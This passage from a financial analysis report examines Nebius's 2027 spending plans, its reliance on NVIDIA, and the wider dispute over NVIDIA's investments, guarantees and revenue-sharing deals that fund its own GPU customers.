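For 2027 Nebius plans revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion, about four times the 2026 figure, and capital expenditure of $40 billion to $45 billion. It expects customers to prepay $17 billion to $20 billion. Management thinks prepayments, loans secured on customer contracts and the company's own cash can cover 75% to 85% of the spending. The remaining $6 billion to $11 billion would have to come from elsewhere, such as new shares or ordinary borrowing. Another $2 billion from NVIDIA would cover at most a third of that gap.

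Nebius also expects to break even before tax in the last quarter of 2027. That forecast is based on a five-year life for its computing equipment, up from the four years it used in 2024. The longer period cuts yearly depreciation on its chips by a fifth, so the break-even date depends partly on an accounting estimate. If customers lose interest in Blackwell chips once Rubin is widely available, four years may prove more accurate.

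Nebius is further along in securing power than in building data centres. By the third quarter it had contracts for 4 gigawatts, and it aimed to have 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That would match the 2030 target in gigawatts, but a power contract only gives Nebius the right to electricity, and it still has to build the data centres and buy the chips.

### One supplier

Nebius acknowledged its dependence on NVIDIA in its annual report for 2024, and that dependence matters more now that Nebius spends much more. By Volozh's 80% rule of thumb, about $21.6 billion of its 2026 capital expenditure will go on GPUs. NVIDIA shares some of that with the companies that build its systems, but its $2 billion investment is still less than a tenth of Nebius's GPU spending for the year.

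The clusters Nebius has announced in Finland, France, Iceland, Israel, Britain and the United States all use NVIDIA GPUs. Nebius has had more choice over other parts, such as central processors, which come from Intel or AMD in standard eight-GPU servers, and storage, which many suppliers sell. The March agreement commits Nebius to early use of NVIDIA's Vera processors and BlueField storage systems as well as its Rubin GPUs.

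The Meta contract may make Nebius more dependent on NVIDIA than the investment does. It specifies Vera Rubin, so Nebius could not fill the order with AMD's GPUs unless Meta agreed, even if they were cheaper or arrived sooner. If Rubin ships late, Nebius will have to wait. NVIDIA would lose a little too, as a shareholder, but it could sell the same chips to another cloud company.

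## The dispute over NVIDIA funding its own customers, 2025 to 2026

NVIDIA's $2 billion investment in Nebius was a small part of what it invested in other companies in 2026. In the nine months to 25 October, NVIDIA spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It also promised to cover some customers' rent and to buy computing power that others could not sell. Critics call this circular financing because some of the money returns to NVIDIA as sales.

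### How vendor financing works

Suppose NVIDIA pays $1 billion for new shares in a neocloud, and the neocloud spends all of it on NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA records $1 billion of revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 75%, so the chips cost about $250 million to make and NVIDIA records a gross profit of about $750 million. It also records the shares as a $1 billion asset. Since the neocloud returned the $1 billion by buying chips, NVIDIA's cash falls by only the $250 million or so it spent making them.

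If the neocloud fails and its shares become worthless, NVIDIA writes off $1 billion. Counting its earlier profit, NVIDIA loses $250 million on the whole deal, before tax and running costs. But the revenue stays in the accounts for the year of the sale, while the write-off appears later as an investment loss.

This assumes that NVIDIA had no other buyer for the chips. If another company would have paid $1 billion in cash, NVIDIA could have made $750 million instead of losing $250 million, so backing the failed customer cost it $1 billion. Funding customers when chips are scarce therefore puts a lot of NVIDIA's money at risk and adds little to its total sales. When chips are plentiful, NVIDIA risks only a quarter of the sale price and can gain sales that would not otherwise have happened.

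Real customers also have to pay for buildings and power. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that a gigawatt of data centre now costs about $60 billion, of which NVIDIA can earn about $40 billion. But an investment can also help a customer borrow. Lenders typically won't finance a whole GPU purchase, and NVIDIA's equity helps cover the rest (Parekh, 2026). A $1 billion investment could therefore lead to more than $1 billion of chip orders.

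NVIDIA has three other ways to support a customer, and none of them requires cash at the start:

- **Guarantees.** NVIDIA promises to pay a customer's debt or rent if the customer defaults. This makes lenders and landlords more willing to deal with the customer.
- **Promises to buy capacity.** NVIDIA agrees to rent GPUs that a neocloud cannot rent to anyone else. This can cost NVIDIA money even if the neocloud stays in business, but NVIDIA gets computing power in return.
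- **Revenue sharing.** NVIDIA guarantees a neocloud a minimum income and takes a share of what it earns above that.

### The OpenAI plan and the Lucent comparison

The dispute intensified in September 2025, when NVIDIA announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use NVIDIA's systems in its new data centres. The agreement was non-binding and depended on progress with buildings and power, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Is the Stalled Nvidia-OpenAI Megadeal AI’s First Domino to Fall?* (2026).

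NVIDIA and OpenAI had still not signed a final contract in December, and NVIDIA had told shareholders there was "no assurance" of completing the investment (Fortune, 2025). At the end of January, the Wall Street Journal reported that talks had broken down after some people at NVIDIA raised concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). The original plan seems to have ended then, but NVIDIA kept investing in AI developers and by August 2026 had put nearly $50 billion into the leading ones.

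In *Circular Financing*, Tunguz (2025) compared NVIDIA's investments with the loans that Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, made to young telecom companies in the late 1990s so that they could buy its equipment. Lucent's sales grew while credit was easy. When many of those companies went bankrupt, Lucent lost both the loans and the future orders.

NVIDIA has mostly bought shares in its customers instead of lending to them. Buying shares is riskier for NVIDIA, since lenders get paid first, but safer for the customer. NVIDIA can also afford much larger losses than Lucent could. Its net profit was $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026.

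### The short sellers and NVIDIA's memo

Two well-known short sellers, Jim Chanos and Michael Burry, took up the criticism in November 2025. Short sellers profit when a share price falls. Chanos had predicted the collapse of the energy company Enron, and Burry had bet against the American housing market before 2008.

Chanos objected to NVIDIA investing in loss-making companies that then order its chips. He named Nebius, along with OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave, according to *Nvidia Faces Short Seller Scrutiny Over Potential AI Financing and Demand Risks*. Burry compared NVIDIA to Cisco, the networking company at the centre of the dot-com boom, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*. He also criticised NVIDIA's share buybacks and share-based staff pay, which have little to do with its customers.

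NVIDIA replied in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts, described in Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. A little-known newsletter writer had prompted the memo by claiming that NVIDIA was using vendor financing to inflate its sales, as Lucent had. NVIDIA denied using vendor financing. It said its investments were small compared with its sales and that customers paid in about 53 days, not over several years, according to *Nvidia hits back at short seller as leaked memo goes public*.

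In *Nvidia's 'I'm Not Enron' memo has people asking a lot of questions*, an article for The Verge, Lopatto (2025) found no credible reason to suspect fraud. But she quoted an analyst who considered neoclouds to be, in effect, extensions of NVIDIA that need debt to grow. Circular financing can be a bad risk even when it is legal and fully disclosed, so clearing NVIDIA of fraud doesn't settle the dispute.

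NVIDIA's argument that its investments were small was fair at the time, but it no longer holds. In the first nine months of that financial year, its share purchases equaled about 3% of its revenue. In the same months of 2026, they equaled about 20%, at $58.1 billion against revenue of $294 billion. Much of the money went to AI developers and private companies that finance infrastructure, and not all of it will return to NVIDIA as chip orders.

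Customers are also taking longer to pay NVIDIA. The average rose to 60 days by July 2026, and customers' unpaid bills in October imply about 64. NVIDIA attributed the July increase to longer payment terms for certain customers with strong credit ratings. Those terms are a form of credit, but they are not evidence that NVIDIA is keeping weak customers in business.

Chanos's criticism did not fit Nebius well in 2025. Nebius spent far more than it earned that year, but NVIDIA's $25 million was less than 1% of Nebius's spending on property and equipment. The criticism fits better after the $2 billion deal of March 2026.

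### CoreWeave's $6.3 billion backstop

NVIDIA gave CoreWeave a kind of support that it is not known to have given Nebius. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an order from NVIDIA with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, NVIDIA must buy any computing power that CoreWeave cannot rent out.

NVIDIA's March 2026 investment gave Nebius $2 billion to spend straight away, while CoreWeave's agreement with NVIDIA gave it some protection against empty data centres. NVIDIA can lose everything it paid for its Nebius stake, but it owes Nebius nothing more under that deal if demand falls. Under the CoreWeave agreement, a fall in demand would oblige NVIDIA to rent GPUs that other companies no longer wanted.

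Nebius's closest equivalent is Meta's promise to buy up to $15 billion of spare capacity. Meta does not sell GPUs to Nebius, so this is not vendor financing.

### Credit support for a share of revenue

On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA offered neoclouds a broader version of the CoreWeave arrangement. *Nvidia's Next Move?* (Patrizio, 2026) explains that banks usually want to see a long contract with a large, creditworthy customer before they lend money for GPUs. That makes it hard for a neocloud to serve start-ups, which may want GPUs for only a year or two. By guaranteeing the neocloud a minimum income, NVIDIA takes the place of the large customer.

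In return, NVIDIA gets a share of the revenue above the minimum. It initially proposed 50%, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Suppose NVIDIA guarantees a neocloud $100 million a year at that share. If the neocloud rents out $160 million of computing power, NVIDIA receives $30 million. If it rents out only $70 million, NVIDIA buys $30 million of capacity itself.

*Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the offer as a way for neoclouds to avoid paying the full cost upfront. But neoclouds still pay NVIDIA for its chips, with money they borrow elsewhere. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, told investors in August that "we're not making loans" and that NVIDIA would "get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rental income.

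The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported that NVIDIA had paused some of these deals. According to Reuters, some employees had told customers that the programme could attract antitrust scrutiny. Neoclouds had also objected to the conditions, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026). NVIDIA wanted to vet the neoclouds' customers and have the neoclouds divide capacity among several smaller AI companies instead of renting it all to one large buyer. Several neoclouds thought they should choose their own customers.

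NVIDIA responded that the model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand." The Journal had reported a pause in some deals, not the end of the programme, so NVIDIA's response does not contradict its report.

### The $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI

NVIDIA's largest guarantee is for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* reported that NVIDIA was considering a $250 billion guarantee in July 2026, and that its shares fell 4.5% in a morning when the news came out. Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee* (2026) reported that NVIDIA reduced the amount after investors raised concerns. In August NVIDIA settled on a maximum of $105 billion.

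The guarantee covers land, power and buildings, but not chips. *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out the terms from NVIDIA's filings. Each building's guarantee starts with its lease, and NVIDIA expects the first to start in its 2029 financial year. NVIDIA pays only if OpenAI defaults, and then only the part of a guaranteed minimum value that a new tenant or a sale does not cover. OpenAI must repay whatever NVIDIA pays. The maximum NVIDIA could owe falls as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating.

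These terms make a $105 billion loss very unlikely, but OpenAI's promise to repay NVIDIA would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. The credit-rating agency S&P plans to count $4.2 billion of the guarantee as NVIDIA debt in the 2029 financial year and about $37.7 billion in 2032.

In exchange, the campus will house only NVIDIA equipment, with limited exceptions. Filling the 4.25-gigawatt first stage once would bring NVIDIA about $170 billion in sales, at $40 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI could replace the chips several times during a 20-year lease. The guarantee therefore protects a large future market for NVIDIA from rival chips, including those OpenAI is designing.

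### What the totals include

In October 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* added up NVIDIA's disclosed commitments. Dina (2026) reported that the total included $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion invested in or promised directly to AI cloud companies. The headline is a little misleading, because the $164.5 billion almost certainly includes the $105 billion for OpenAI's campus, and OpenAI is not a neocloud. The $7 billion probably includes NVIDIA's $2 billion for Nebius.

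NVIDIA published newer figures on 17 November. Several of the totals below overlap, so adding them together would count some commitments twice.

| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $164.5 billion | July quarter, plus the August guarantee | Guarantees and other support for data centres |
| More than $7 billion | July quarter | Investments in AI cloud companies, made or agreed |
| $58.1 billion | Nine months to 25 October | Shares bought in all kinds of companies |
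| $118 billion | 25 October | Maximum guarantees, including $105 billion for OpenAI's campus |
| $32 billion | 25 October | Future commitments to neoclouds |
| $540 billion | October quarter | Commitments to suppliers and customers |

The largest total, $540 billion, comes from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Of this, $390 billion is for supplies NVIDIA needs to build its own products. The remaining $150 billion equals the $118 billion of guarantees plus the $32 billion for neoclouds, so less than 30% of the total concerns customers.

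NVIDIA had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is weak evidence that the guarantees are safe, since those involving OpenAI have not started yet.

Kress also said in November that some of NVIDIA's support depends on a project's progress, but reports differ on which support she meant. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) applied the conditions to the guarantee for OpenAI, saying that it takes effect only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. Cape Fear Advisors applied them to the $32 billion for neoclouds, which NVIDIA owes only after the neocloud has arranged financing, installed the equipment and had it accepted. Cape Fear's reading seems more likely, because the OpenAI guarantee has its own starting conditions.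 If so, lenders and shareholders bear the risk that a data centre is never finished, with NVIDIA taking on the risk that it lacks customers once it is built.

Kress, who was interim chief executive after Huang's departure, told analysts that NVIDIA would look "very deeply" at a company before helping to finance its data centre. Her caution may not last, because Huang, who had led the expansion of these deals, returned on 23 November.

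### Demand, shared losses and power over customers

The critics' first charge is that NVIDIA creates its own demand. NVIDIA's best answer is that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. In August it expected sales to grow about 70% in its next financial year, while customers' forecasts implied that sales would double. It also expected about a quarter of its business to come from AI developers that it supports financially.

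On these figures, if NVIDIA sells 100 units this year, customers will want roughly 200 next year and it will be able to supply about 170. If the supported developers account for a quarter of the 200, everyone else still wants 150, or almost 90% of what NVIDIA can make. Most of its sales therefore do not seem to depend on its own financing. But customers may order less than forecast, and some of the other customers are cloud companies that rent GPUs to the same AI developers. Demand may also depend on easy credit from other lenders, a concern Fortune (2026) reported when NVIDIA announced a plan to raise $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure.

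The criticism that NVIDIA's losses would come at the same time is harder to answer. If AI spending fell, NVIDIA would sell fewer chips, its shares in customers would lose value, and more customers would need the support it has promised. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that this leaves NVIDIA "double exposed". NVIDIA replies that other customers could use the same chips. This would limit NVIDIA's losses if one neocloud failed for its own reasons, but would help much less if the whole market had too many GPUs.

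Investors experienced this on a small scale in October 2026, when shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15% to 20% in a week and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%. Firmus, an Australian neocloud that had joined the revenue-sharing programme, abandoned its stock-market listing, and NVIDIA was reportedly discussing a further investment in it. The episode supports NVIDIA's claim that neoclouds struggle to raise money. But some investors had stayed away from Firmus because they thought it was overpriced, so NVIDIA may end up funding companies that others have good reasons to avoid.

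NVIDIA would probably survive a bad downturn. The most it could owe under its guarantees is less than its profit from two recent quarters, though its profit would shrink in a downturn. A neocloud with large debts would be much less able to absorb losses.

The evidence for NVIDIA's power over its customers is more limited, since the account of the vetting conditions comes mainly from unnamed sources. If the account is accurate, the concern is serious, because NVIDIA already decides which neoclouds get scarce chips and would also influence which AI companies can rent them. NVIDIA may have wanted to avoid relying on one tenant, as a careful lender would. But spreading capacity among small companies would also weaken large buyers, some of which are designing chips to compete with NVIDIA's.

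### What NVIDIA is known to have given Nebius

NVIDIA's two share investments in Nebius and its technical help are well documented. Nebius also gets some NVIDIA products early. NVIDIA said in August that Nebius would be the first to receive its Groq 3 LPX system, which generates AI responses at high speed, and Nebius was among the first five cloud companies to get Vera Rubin racks, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

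The other kinds of support are documented for other companies: the capacity backstop for CoreWeave, revenue sharing for Sharon AI and Firmus, and the $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's campus. Nebius could still be an unnamed recipient of smaller commitments. According to Jon Peddie Research, NVIDIA was guaranteeing up to $3.5 billion of leases in July for "certain AI cloud partners", and Nebius leases a lot of data-centre space. The $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds could also include Nebius.
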